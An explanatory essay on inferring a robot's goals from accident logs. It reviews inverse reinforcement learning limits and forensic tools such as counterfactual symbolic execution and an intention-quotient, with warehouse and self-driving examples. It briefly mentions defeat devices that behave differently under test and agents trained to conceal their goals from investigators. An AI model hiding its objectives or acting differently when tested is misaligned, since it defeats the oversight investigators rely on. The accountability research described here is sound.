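The expression (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to a robot that keeps following the policy (I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1). The inequality therefore requires the policy's move from every state to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other move would. If *R* is zero, every state has a value of zero, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds for any policy.

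Ng and Russell added rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Their main rule prefers the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies score the same, but it makes the inferred reward depend on the rule as well as on the behaviour.

### A warehouse robot with three possible rewards

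Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a box. It can squeeze past a worker, which takes 6 seconds and has a 0.5 probability of contact, or take a clear route, which takes 10 seconds. It takes the shorter route and hits the worker.

An investigator considers three reward functions. Each subtracts 1 point per second, and they differ only in the points they give for contact: −3 for a "careful" robot, 0 for an "indifferent" one and +5 for a "hostile" one. For the careful robot, the short route scores −6 + 0.5 × (−3) = −7.5 on average, which is higher than the −10 for the clear route. The first row of the table gives the scores for all three robots, and the other rows give two further choices that the investigator could set up.

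| Choice | Careful (−3) | Indifferent (0) | Hostile (+5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds with a 0.5 chance of contact, or 10 seconds clear | −7.5 against −10: goes past the worker | −6 against −10: goes past the worker | −3.5 against −10: goes past the worker |
| 6 seconds with certain contact, or 8 seconds clear | −9 against −8: avoids the worker | −6 against −8: makes contact | −1 against −8: makes contact |
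| 8 seconds with certain contact, or 6 seconds clear | −11 against −6: avoids the worker | −8 against −6: avoids the worker | −3 against −6: makes contact |

All three robots choose the route that led to the accident. Contact is the goal under the hostile reward and a foreseen side effect under the other two, but the recording would look the same. The injury adds no evidence about which reward the robot had, because each robot had committed to the route before chance determined whether there would be contact. The careful robot can be identified from the second row, where only it avoids the worker, and the hostile robot from the third, where only it makes contact when contact also slows the robot down.

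The accident does rule out large penalties for contact, though. If contact is worth *c* points, the robot prefers the short route only when −6 + 0.5*c* > −10, or *c* > −8. A robot that lost 100 points for touching someone would have taken the long route. So the investigator can say that this robot penalized a collision less than it penalized 8 seconds of delay, and a safety inspector might not need to know more. The label "careful" is also generous, since a robot with a penalty of 3 will accept a certain collision with the worker whenever that saves more than three seconds.

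Even the limit of −8 depends on the robot's estimate of the chance of contact. If that estimate were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the robot would take the short route for any *c* above −80. As with the driveway robot, a poor estimate of the risk can look like indifference to harm.

Ng and Russell's margin rule selects the hostile reward because the short route leads by 6.5 points under it, compared with 4 under the indifferent reward and 2.5 under the careful one. Their method can also include a preference for rewards that are zero in most places, and if the analyst makes that preference strong enough, the method selects the indifferent reward instead. An expert witness could therefore get either result from the same recording by changing a setting in the analysis, and neither result would be evidence of the robot's actual objective.

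### Which ambiguities further evidence can remove

Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. One of them, *experimental unidentifiability*, occurs when the situations observed so far do not distinguish between rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The three warehouse rewards are an example, and the two extra choices resolve the ambiguity. In Amin and Singh's similar example, an agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. When the experimenters move the walls, they find that the agent heads for y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

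*Representational unidentifiability* remains however many situations the investigator tries. A robot that loses 2 points per second and 6 for contact will always behave like the careful robot, because their rewards differ only in scale. Adding a fixed amount to the reward for every state also changes nothing in Amin and Singh's setting, where the robot keeps going forever. In the warehouse, where a trip ends sooner on some routes, the fixed amount would have to be per trip. Amin and Singh also put the zero reward in this class, because an agent that values nothing could behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal. When the true reward is not the same everywhere, they count an inference as successful if it recovers the reward apart from its scale and the added constant.

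By that standard, experiments can in principle succeed completely. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find the best and worst states. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Those odds give the state's value. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

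A similar test works in the warehouse. If the clear route takes *g* seconds longer than a route with certain contact, the robot makes contact only when *c* is above −*g*. Suppose the investigator has narrowed *c* to between −8 and −2. Testing with a gap of 5 seconds shows which half of the range contains the true value, and each further test halves the range again.

Real experimenters cannot redesign the world freely, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only add or remove walls on a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated value of any square averaged over 5 points, even for the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings. Amin and Singh found that using several mazes worked well when they chose each one to rule out as many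 of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible.

In the main version of these experiments, the observer learns the agent's whole policy for each maze. A log of one accident records a single trajectory, so it shows the robot's actions only in the states it passed through. Any reward that could explain those few actions remains possible.

### What the results of 2025 and 2026 add

Recent work has defined these limits more exactly but has not removed them. Much of it assumes a *soft-optimal* agent, which chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Its behavior reveals more about its objective than a perfect agent's would, because how often it chooses each action indicates how much better one is than another. Economists use closely related methods, called dynamic discrete choice models, to infer people's preferences from a series of decisions.

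According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited data on such an agent leaves one family of changes to the reward undetectable. Amin and Singh did not encounter this family because their rewards depended only on the state, whereas here the reward can also depend on the action. Each change in the family is built from an arbitrary number for every state, called its potential. The reward for each move changes by the discount factor times the potential of the state the robot enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trip, these terms cancel except at the start and the end, so they never favour one route over another.

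In the warehouse, ignoring discounting, the careful robot's −3 for contact could equally be +2 at the moment of contact followed by −5 on the next step. The robot would make the same choices in every situation, because only the total matters. But an analyst who looked only at the moment of contact would report a reward for hitting people in one version and a penalty in the other.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) handles this by adding a normalisation, a convention that picks one representative from each family of equivalent rewards. An analyst might declare that a certain action always earns zero. The calculation then gives a single answer, but two experts who use different conventions can still report different numbers for the same robot. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead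 makes assumptions about the form of the reward, such as sparsity, meaning that few of its entries differ from zero. Sparsity is plausible when the reward was written by hand by engineers, who tend to use few terms. The evidence for it would then come from knowledge of engineers rather than from the recording.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, besides changes in potential, changes to the reward in situations that the observed policy never reaches cannot be inferred from the data. This second limit matters more for accidents. If the warehouse robot has never encountered a person lying on the floor, its past behaviour is compatible with any reward for running one over.

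Variety in the observations helps more than quantity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity for soft-optimal agents. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a later proof that enough variety between environments can guarantee that an inferred reward carries over to new ones, even if the observations don't fully determine the reward. A company with a thousand robots in fifty warehouses may have that variety in its logs, but someone investigating a single collision does not.

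### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of planning

All these methods assume that the robot is reasonably good at maximizing its reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They were thinking of humans, who plan badly in systematic ways, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

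Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer knows the complete policy and wants to find the planner and reward behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

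Unlike the experimental ambiguity in the warehouse, this ambiguity cannot be reduced by more observation, because the theorem already gives the observer the whole policy. The careful robot loses 1 point per second and 3 for contact, and it picks the highest score. Suppose a second robot has exactly the opposite reward, gaining 1 point per second and 3 for contact, and its planner always picks the lowest score. In the first choice in the table, it scores going past the worker at +7.5 and the clear route at +10, so it goes past the worker. When contact is certain in 6 seconds, the scores are +9 and +8, so it avoids the worker. The two robots do the same thing in every possible situation, even though the first robot's reward penalizes delay and collisions and the second's rewards them.

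Even if the second description seems absurd, a preference for simpler explanations cannot be relied on to find the true split between reward and planner, and it barely distinguishes a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. By this measure, the reversed description is almost as simple as the original, because it adds only two minus signs, one in the reward and one in the planner. They also found three "degenerate" descriptions that are about as short as any can be. In the first, the agent's reward is zero and its planner simply follows the policy. In the second, the agent earns a point for doing whatever it in fact does, and its planner chooses the action that earns a point immediately. The third reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner in the second.

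They proved these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that the split people would find reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones. A reasonable split has to account for how strong each human bias is (for instance, why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than for wine). People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has yet found a simple method for making the split.

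That part of the argument has a gap. A very complicated split can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour if a planner working on a reward produced it. It is uncertain whether human brains work like that, but some robots do, because their software contains a planner and a reward function as separate pieces of code. A list of such a robot's responses to every situation would be far longer than that software, so the simplest split is probably close to the truth. But the reversed version would be only a few symbols longer, and that difference is a poor basis for deciding whether a machine was trying to hurt someone.

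People constantly judge each other's aims and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, which no amount of observation could supply, about which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. Accident investigators make such assumptions too when they take it for granted that engineers meant the planner to maximise its score and did not mean the robot to run into people. Those are good assumptions about most companies, but an investigator who suspects sabotage or a sign error in the code cannot rely on them.

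The reversed reading predicts the same movements as the original, so the difference between them doesn't matter for predicting whether the robot will hit someone again. It does matter to someone who wants to explain the collision by the robot's objective.

### When the assumed model of the robot is slightly wrong

Most analysts avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a *behavioural model*, a rule for how an agent's policy follows from its reward. Skalse and Abate studied the three most common models. One assumes the agent always acts optimally. In another, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so small mistakes are common and large ones rare. The third assumes the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its behaviour.

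If the agent follows either of the two noisy models, unlimited data from one environment yield a reward that ranks every policy in that environment exactly as the true reward does. If the agent always acts optimally, the inferred reward agrees with the true one about which policies are best but can rank the others differently.

The guarantee ends when the environment changes. Suppose the warehouse robot earned +5 for contact and lost 8 for passing the worker without contact. On the original route, where the two outcomes are equally likely, these average −1.5, the same as the careful robot's expected loss. As long as the chance of contact stays at 0.5, nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching that choice. But if contact becomes certain, the careful robot turns away, while the robot rewarded for contact drives into the worker because it scores −1 for driving on and −8 for turning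 away. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred in one environment can be as wrong as their measure allows in another, even if the two environments differ only slightly.

Small errors in the behavioural model can be just as serious. The optimal model is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model still ranks policies correctly if the analyst misjudges how noisy the agent is, but not if the analyst makes any other mistake. None of the three models can guarantee a roughly correct reward if the analyst is slightly wrong about the discount factor or the probabilities of what happens after each action.

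An analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge a robot's objective. Suppose that hitting a worker earns a robot 2 points immediately and a penalty ten seconds later, when a supervisor's stop signal registers. If each second of delay multiplies rewards and penalties by 0.99, a robot that goes ahead must have a penalty below about 2.2 points. If the factor is 0.9, the penalty could be as high as 5.7. An analyst who assumed 0.99 for a robot that used 0.9 could therefore underestimate its penalty for hitting the worker by more than half. Skalse and Abate remark that engineers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which one produced a given policy.

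These worst-case results mean that an analyst cannot rule out a large error, but they give little indication of how often one occurs. Some of the troublesome rewards are also odd, like the one that punishes a robot for not touching a worker, and an investigator with good reason to exclude them has fewer candidates to consider. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

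*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that do not shrink future rewards by a constant factor. It is mainly concerned with people, who can change their minds as time passes. For example, someone buys a gym membership intending to exercise, but prefers to go home once the effort is close. The paper shows that the behaviour of such agents does not generally contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best by the agent's own reward.

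Their framework also covers agents that count all outcomes within a fixed number of steps and none after that. Many robots plan roughly this way. A robot that plans four seconds ahead gives no weight to a collision in the fifth second, however large its penalty for collisions. An analyst who assumed it planned further ahead would conclude that the penalty was small.

### What changes when investigators can inspect the planner

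Investigators can sometimes identify a robot's planner by inspecting its internals, which nobody can do with a person. *Learning human preferences*, an online essay that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's result, distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, an investigator can run the system in any situation and see what it does. With *white-box* access, the investigator can also follow the algorithm step by step. *Structured white-box* access adds reliable labels for each part's role, such as "beliefs" or "preferences".

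For a robot that has a separate planner and a written reward or cost function, white-box access removes most of the difficulties. One line of code shows whether the planner picks the highest or the lowest score, which rules out the reversed robot. The program also contains the discount factor, the planning horizon and the assumed effects of each action, which Skalse and Abate found dangerous to guess. If the robot logged its estimate of the chance of contact, the investigator can recalculate the choice that led to the accident. The investigator can read the contact penalty directly, so there is hardly any need to infer it with inverse reinforcement learning. The investigator must still check that this is the version of the code that was running at the time.

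Labels remain a weak point. The essay argues that the parts of an unlabelled program can be assigned "beliefs" and "preferences" in many ways, and that simplicity again tends to favour degenerate assignments, in which a single part accounts for nearly all the behaviour. A commenter on the essay compares white-box access to reading source code with every name replaced by a random string, and asks what happens if no part of the robot corresponds to "preferences". In the Cruise case, the company's documents supplied labels, and Exponent could check them against the car's behaviour. Such checks matter because a label records what a programmer meant, and a cost term called "safety" might measure only the distance to the shelves.

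Inspection helps much less when the robot runs on a learned policy. Engineers may know the training reward and every detail of the training algorithm, but the finished network may not maximise that reward, and it may contain no separate planner or list of scores. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a planner turns a reward into a policy, so the planner here is the entire training process, including the data and the random starting values. Engineers can rerun that process, but they cannot easily work backwards through it from one collision to a goal. Whether the network's internals contain a readable goal is a separate empirical question.

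A copy of the software is still valuable because the investigator can test the same policy on the second and third warehouse choices and see whether it turns away from the worker, without understanding how it decides. The investigator can restart the program from the same stored state as often as they like, but can't run the same tests on a human driver in the state of mind they were in when they caused an accident.

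## Testing the robot's program on situations that did not happen

An investigator who has the robot's program can change one fact in the log and check whether the robot would still have made the same move. This test distinguishes the two driveway robots that backed into a woman, one because of a bad rear sensor and the other because it had no penalty for hitting people. The investigator takes the logged moment, with a car apparently turning in, and gives each program the input "person behind". The robot with no penalty still reverses, but the one with the bad sensor goes forward because its program heavily penalizes hitting people.

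A *counterfactual query* is a question about what the same policy would have done in a different situation. The simplest way to answer one is replay, which means loading the stored state, changing a value and running the program again. Each run covers only one situation, and another car's position can take millions of values, so a thousand runs with the same result leave most of them untested. Replay also shows only what the robot would choose, not how much that choice would affect the chance of harm. Two overlapping teams, mostly at Yale and Graz University of Technology, have worked on these problems. One built a tool that proves what a program would do across a whole range of situations, and the other measures how close a policy comes to making the harm as likely as possible.

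### Proving what a program would do

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presented soid, a tool for investigating a program's decision. The investigator picks the critical moment in the log, and soid turns what the robot had registered into a list of equations, such as "other car's position = 1.376" and "other car's signal = right". The investigator then changes some of the equations, giving each a new value (a position of 1.250) or a range (anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5), and names a behaviour, such as moving off.

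There are three kinds of query. A factual query checks whether the program did what it appeared to do. A "might" query checks whether the program would show the behaviour in at least one of the altered situations, and a "would" query checks whether it would do so in all of them. For the last two, soid excludes the situation that really occurred, so the answer depends only on situations that did not happen.

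To answer, soid uses *symbolic execution*, which means running a program with symbols in place of some of its input values. Suppose a car's only rule is to move if the other car is signalling right and is more than 2 metres away, and otherwise to wait. Symbolic execution leaves the distance as an unknown *d*, follows both branches of the rule, and records the condition for each. If the other car is signalling right, the car moves when *d* > 2 and waits when *d* ≤ 2. A program called a logic solver then determines whether any values can satisfy a given set of conditions. To check whether the car would always move at distances between 1 and 5 metres, the solver searches for a distance in that range at which it waits. It finds one, such as 1.5 metres, so the answer is no and the investigator has a counterexample. If there were no such distance, the solver would have proved that the car always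 moves in that range.

Everything before the chosen moment stays as logged, and the outside world does not change while the program decides, so the investigator does not need to simulate traffic or physics. But the test shows only what the robot would have decided, and a car that would have braked might still have crashed. The investigator also chooses which situations to test and can set up impossible ones. Judson and colleagues compare this freedom to waving a magic wand and trust a human expert to use it sensibly.

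Soid analyses the whole program, so it can expose faults outside the learned part. In a second case study, a program used a decision tree to sort people by health risk. The code that fed the tree was written for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so it calculated body mass indexes that were far too low. The program rated one person as low risk, and soid showed in about four seconds that a different weight would have produced a high-risk rating. Testing only the tree would have missed the fault, because the tree itself was sound. Similarly, a robot could hit someone because of a conversion error between its distance sensor and its policy, and an investigator who examined only the policy might blame the robot's objective.

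### Three cars that made the same move

The main case study is a crash at a simulated intersection. A self-driving car detects that another car is signalling a right turn and enters the intersection without the right of way. The other car goes straight, and the self-driving car hits its side. The self-driving car is at fault, but the investigator wants to know what it was trying to do.

Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the car that all made this move. The "standard" car's reward function penalised crashes heavily, rewarded speed, and allowed the car to go without the right of way if that was safe. The "impatient" car earned 2,000 points for completing its route and neither gained nor lost points for a collision. The "pathological" car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for completing its route. A real-world example might be a car that stages crashes for insurance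 fraud.

Two queries should distinguish the cars. Could a different turn signal have made the car stay where it was? If the car had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited to bait the other car into crossing in front of it?

| Car | Could another signal have made it stay? | Would it have waited to bait the other car? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
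| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

The test results confirmed the middle column. The impatient and crash-seeking cars moved whatever the signal, while the standard car did not always move. The evidence for the last column is less direct. The closest published query varied the other car's position from 1.0 to 1.5 and checked whether the robot car would ever stay still. The standard and crash-seeking cars sometimes did, but the impatient one never did. The query also let the turn signal vary, and a different signal was already enough to stop the standard car, so it did not test the table's prediction of "no" for that car. The crash-seeking car must have stayed still because of a change in position, since no signal alone could stop it. That fits baiting, but a car may also wait because another car is in its way, so the investigator would have to check the position that the solver returned.

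The results still distinguish the three cars (yes/yes, no/no and no/yes). A recording of the crash could not have done this, because many objectives could have led to the same episode.

The queries do not show that the crash-seeking car meant to cause this crash. Judson and colleagues point out that both the standard and crash-seeking cars would have moved because going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. On that reading, the crash-seeking car saw no opportunity to cause a crash, drove on, and hit the other car by accident. The queries do show a standing disposition to cause crashes, which would matter to a prosecutor or an insurer, but that disposition isn't the reason for this collision.

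Queries can also show which information affected the outcome. In an example that Judson and colleagues describe but do not test, a roadside system mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and warns an approaching car, which later hits the pedestrian. The system's mistake contributed to the crash if the warning made the car brake and a correct warning would have made it brake harder, but it made little difference if the car would have ignored both warnings.

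On a workstation, soid took about 4 seconds to confirm that each car had decided to move and about 8 seconds to answer the signal query. Queries that covered a range of positions took between 138 and 280 seconds. Judson and colleagues put the increase at 20 to 30 times, mostly because the program had 19 possible paths to trace instead of 3. Adding a third car that stood outside the intersection created no new paths but roughly doubled the time. These times are short for an investigation that lasts months, but the programs were small, with only two or three cars in view. A real robot may register dozens of objects, each with its own range of positions and speeds.

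### How close a policy comes to causing the harm

A yes-or-no answer is less useful when chance plays a large part. On an icy road, a driver who brakes may still hit someone, and a driver who accelerates may hit no one. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares a robot's policy with the best and worst results any policy could have achieved.

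The method models the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process and marks the states that count as the harm, such as a collision. For any state *s*, *probabilistic model checking* software then computes three probabilities of eventually reaching the harm: Pmax(s), the highest under any policy; Pmin(s), the lowest under any policy; and Pπ(s), the probability under the robot's own policy. The software calculates these from the model rather than estimating them from sample runs.

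The *scope of agency* is the gap between the extremes:

σ(s) = Pmax(s) − Pmin(s).

The *intention-quotient* is the position of the robot's policy within that gap:

ρ(s) = (Pπ(s) − Pmin(s)) / (Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)).

The quotient ranges from 0, when no policy could have made the harm less likely, to 1, when no policy could have made it more likely. Suppose a car could make the chance of a collision anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and its policy makes it 0.7. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. A second later the car is sliding, and the chance is between 0.8 and 0.9 whatever it does. If its policy makes the chance 0.89, the quotient rises to 0.9, but the agency is only 0.1, so we can infer little from the high quotient.

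For a whole trace, the agency is the average over its states. The quotient is an average too, but each state counts in proportion to its agency:

ρ(trace) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) / Σ σ(s).

For the two moments above, this gives (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.77, with an agency of 0.45. The result is close to 0.75 because the moment when the car had real control has most of the weight.

With perfect knowledge and perfect training, an agent that intended a collision would have a quotient of exactly 1. In the follow-up thesis, Cano Córdoba explains that a real agent's quotient may be lower because its training ended too early, it is balancing several goals, or it trained in a world that differs slightly from the real one. The investigator therefore needs thresholds. In the case study, the agency has to be at least 0.5 before the investigator interprets the quotient. A quotient of 0.75 or more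 is then evidence of intentional behaviour, 0.25 or less is evidence of non-intentional behaviour, and anything in between is inconclusive. Cano Córdoba calls these numbers "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them in advance, with stricter ones where the law requires stronger proof. The quotient is not a probability, so a value of 0.84 does not mean there is an 84 percent chance that the robot was trying to hit someone.

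The investigator must also decide which policies to include in the comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because any car would look aggressive next to one that never moves. This choice can change the result. Suppose normal drivers' chance of hitting someone in some situation ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and the car under investigation has a 0.3 chance. Its quotient is about 0.17, which is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. If the comparison also includes a parked car, the minimum drops to 0, the quotient rises to about 0.38, and the result is inconclusive.

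### The pedestrian on the crossing

In the case study, a car drives along a slippery street towards a crossing, where a parked truck hides a pedestrian. The pedestrian steps out and the car hits them. The car can brake, accelerate or coast, and each action changes its speed by an uncertain amount. The model has about 120,000 states.

For the crash alone, the quotient was 0.73 and the agency was 0.18. The car had behaved almost as badly as it could, but given the road and the view, hardly anything it did would have made a difference, so the investigator could not draw a conclusion.

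Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied the conditions to produce similar traces that also ended in a collision. They changed which stretch of road was slippery and how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian would step in front of a car, and whether the truck was there. They added these scenarios five at a time and averaged the results over five runs.

| Traces analysed | Quotient | Agency | Time (seconds) |
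|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the crash) | 0.73 | 0.18 | not reported |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 traces, both numbers reached their thresholds, and the method classed the car as showing evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian. As with the crash-seeking car at the intersection, this finding describes the policy in general. The car had little influence over the actual crash, and most of the evidence comes from versions of the street where it had more. An investigator can raise the average agency by adding enough dry roads and clear views, so the choice of conditions needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. The procedure keeps adding scenarios until the averages cross a threshold or reach a limit, which gives a borderline case many chances to cross.

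The result also depends on how the harm is defined. Both the 2023 paper and the thesis give a formula that counts a collision whenever the car and pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Taken literally, the formula would count a pedestrian 50 metres ahead of the car. The software presumably required both conditions, since otherwise the car would have "hit" the pedestrian long before reaching the crossing. Even then, a 5-metre threshold would count many near misses as collisions, so a car that merely passes close to people would score higher than it should.

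### Seeking a collision and ignoring the risk

Cano Córdoba and colleagues ran the same analysis on three cars that, according to the thesis, were hand-designed. One drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance, one drives recklessly without taking the pedestrian into account, and one drives cautiously.

| Car | Traces analysed | Quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
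| Opportunistic | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

In this test, a high quotient distinguished the car that sought a collision from the one that ignored the risk. Cano Córdoba explains that a driver who wants to hit the pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless one drives the same way wherever the pedestrian is.

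The careful, indifferent and hostile warehouse robots show that this separation is not guaranteed. If the two routes in each choice are the only policies compared, the quotients are as follows.

| Choice | Agency | Careful | Indifferent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds with a 0.5 chance of contact, or 10 seconds clear | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 seconds with certain contact, or 8 seconds clear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
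| 8 seconds with certain contact, or 6 seconds clear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three, weighted by agency | | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the accident in the top row, even the careful robot has a quotient of 1, because it took the riskier of the two routes. Its agency is exactly 0.5, so with the thresholds from the case study, the method would stop there and report evidence of intentional behaviour. After all three choices, the scores rank the robots in the right order and are close to those of the three cars. Only the bottom choice, where hitting the worker takes longer, separates the hostile robot from the indifferent one. If the fastest route hits the worker in every scenario, a robot that aims only for speed gets the same quotient as one that aims to hit people. An investigator should therefore always include situations where causing the harm would interfere with the robot's ordinary task, even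 when the accident alone seems conclusive.

A high quotient also doesn't show whether the robot causes harm as an end or as a means. A robot that shoves people to clear its path makes contact as reliably as one that values contact for its own sake. The investigator could test for the difference with scenarios in which shoving would not clear the path. The thesis cites work from 2024 that comes closer to this distinction by modeling intentions as instrumental goals.

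A quotient near 0.5 is also ambiguous. A robot that chose its route in the warehouse by tossing a coin would have a quotient of exactly 0.5 in all three choices, close to the reckless car's 0.53. The thesis also proves that the quotient for avoiding a harm is always 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, so avoidance and pursuit are opposite ends of a single scale. Robots that are indifferent, act randomly or have conflicting goals can all score near the middle.

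An average can hide a change in the agent's behavior. Cano Córdoba describes an agent that behaves as if pursuing a harm at every step except the last, and judges the change too little and too late to exonerate it. The thesis also defines *commitment*, which depends on the order of events. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some moment to the end of the trace, its quotient stays high at every step where the outcome is still possible but not yet practically certain. By this definition, a car that aimed at a pedestrian but braked just in time to make a difference was not committed to hitting them, although its average might still be high. The crosswalk study does not apply this definition.

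Neither method has been tested much with people. The soid experiments measured the tool's speed, although its graphical interface is meant for investigators without technical training. Cano Córdoba notes that properly validating the quotient would require asking people to judge the intentions of different agents and comparing their answers with the scores. So far, the scores agree with how the researchers designed three cars.

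### When the model of the world is wrong

The two methods have different weaknesses because only the quotient depends on a model of the robot's surroundings. Suppose a car coasts towards a pedestrian, and the investigators' model gives a 0.1 chance of a collision if the car brakes, 0.7 if it coasts and 0.8 if it accelerates. The car's agency is 0.7 and its quotient is about 0.86, which is evidence of intentional behaviour. But if the road was so icy that braking would have lowered the chance only to 0.65, the agency was 0.15 and the quotient about 0.33, which is inconclusive. The recording of the crash and the car's program are the same in both cases. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a correct model and that many situations lack one, though they expect better simulators to help.

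Even a perfect model of the street would leave out what the robot believed about it. In an example from the thesis, a car's vision system reads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80. Whenever the limit is 30 km/h, the car accelerates to 80, so it would show evidence of intentional speeding, although its objective is to drive as fast as the limit allows. Cano Córdoba defends this result by arguing that the fault is systematic and that, for other road users, the car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but not to change its objective, since the fault is in its vision system.

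A counterfactual query could find this fault if the log stored the number that the car registered. The investigator would change 80 to 30 and ask whether the car would still have driven at 80. If not, that would suggest the fault was in the vision system. The method is harder to use when a robot's program turns camera images directly into movements, because there may be no stored number to change. The investigator would then have to edit the image, and could not be sure that the edit changed only the sign.

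### When investigators cannot test the right program

Both methods test the program that the investigator has, which may not be the one that caused the harm. Manufacturers update robots remotely, sometimes soon after an accident. Testing only the repaired version of Cruise's software, for example, would not have explained why the old version drove on. A robot that keeps learning after delivery, like the care-home lifting robot, can change without any update. The investigator needs a copy of the software as it was at the moment of the harm, including whatever it had learned.

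The shorter published version of *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024) assumes that both the log and the program match the real-world execution. It suggests logging methods that make tampering detectable, and cryptographic techniques that can prove which program produced a result. These safeguards should also make it harder for a maker to hide a "defeat device", which is code that makes a product behave differently under test. Some carmakers used such code to pass emissions tests. If investigators have the complete program, symbolic execution may reveal a defeat device, because it explores every path that the altered facts allow.

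At present, soid assumes a deterministic program, one that always makes the same choice from the same inputs and stored state. The intention-quotient extends to random policies in principle, because Pπ(s) is already a probability. But an investigator who does not know how the robot randomises has to run it many times in each situation to estimate that probability. One accident is also weaker evidence about a random policy, because a robot that almost always brakes may have caused the accident on a rare occasion when it did not.

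Large neural networks are the biggest practical gap. Judson and colleagues list support for deep networks as future work, probably using existing tools for verifying them. The quotient requires a table-like policy that assigns an action to each state of the model, so someone would first have to translate the network into that form, at least for the relevant states. In 2025 Cano Córdoba still described the crosswalk study as a toy example and listed the analysis of trained agents in demanding applications as future work. Many newer robots run on such networks, so for now investigators must test them mainly through ordinary replay and simulation, which can find revealing cases but cannot prove that there are no others.

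If the maker withholds the program, neither method can be used. The thesis suggests reconstructing the policy from recorded behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning. It warns that the reconstruction must be accurate before it is used to hold anyone accountable, and that an agent trained to conceal its goals could defeat this method. An investigator could also buy a robot of the same model and stage the accident with a dummy. This would not require the maker's cooperation, but it would test only the situations the investigator thought to stage, and the purchased robot might run different software. Where a court can order disclosure, the program is much more useful than either substitute.

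### What "intention" means in these findings

Both groups use "intention" in a functional sense. Judson and colleagues argue that courts already judge people in a similar way. A court cannot replay a defendant's thoughts, so it decides whether the facts show conduct consistent with a purpose. They apply the same standard to a program, whatever happens inside it, and quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." Cano Córdoba and colleagues are slightly more cautious. They claim only evidence of intentional behaviour, because an intention depends on what an agent believes and their method does not examine beliefs.

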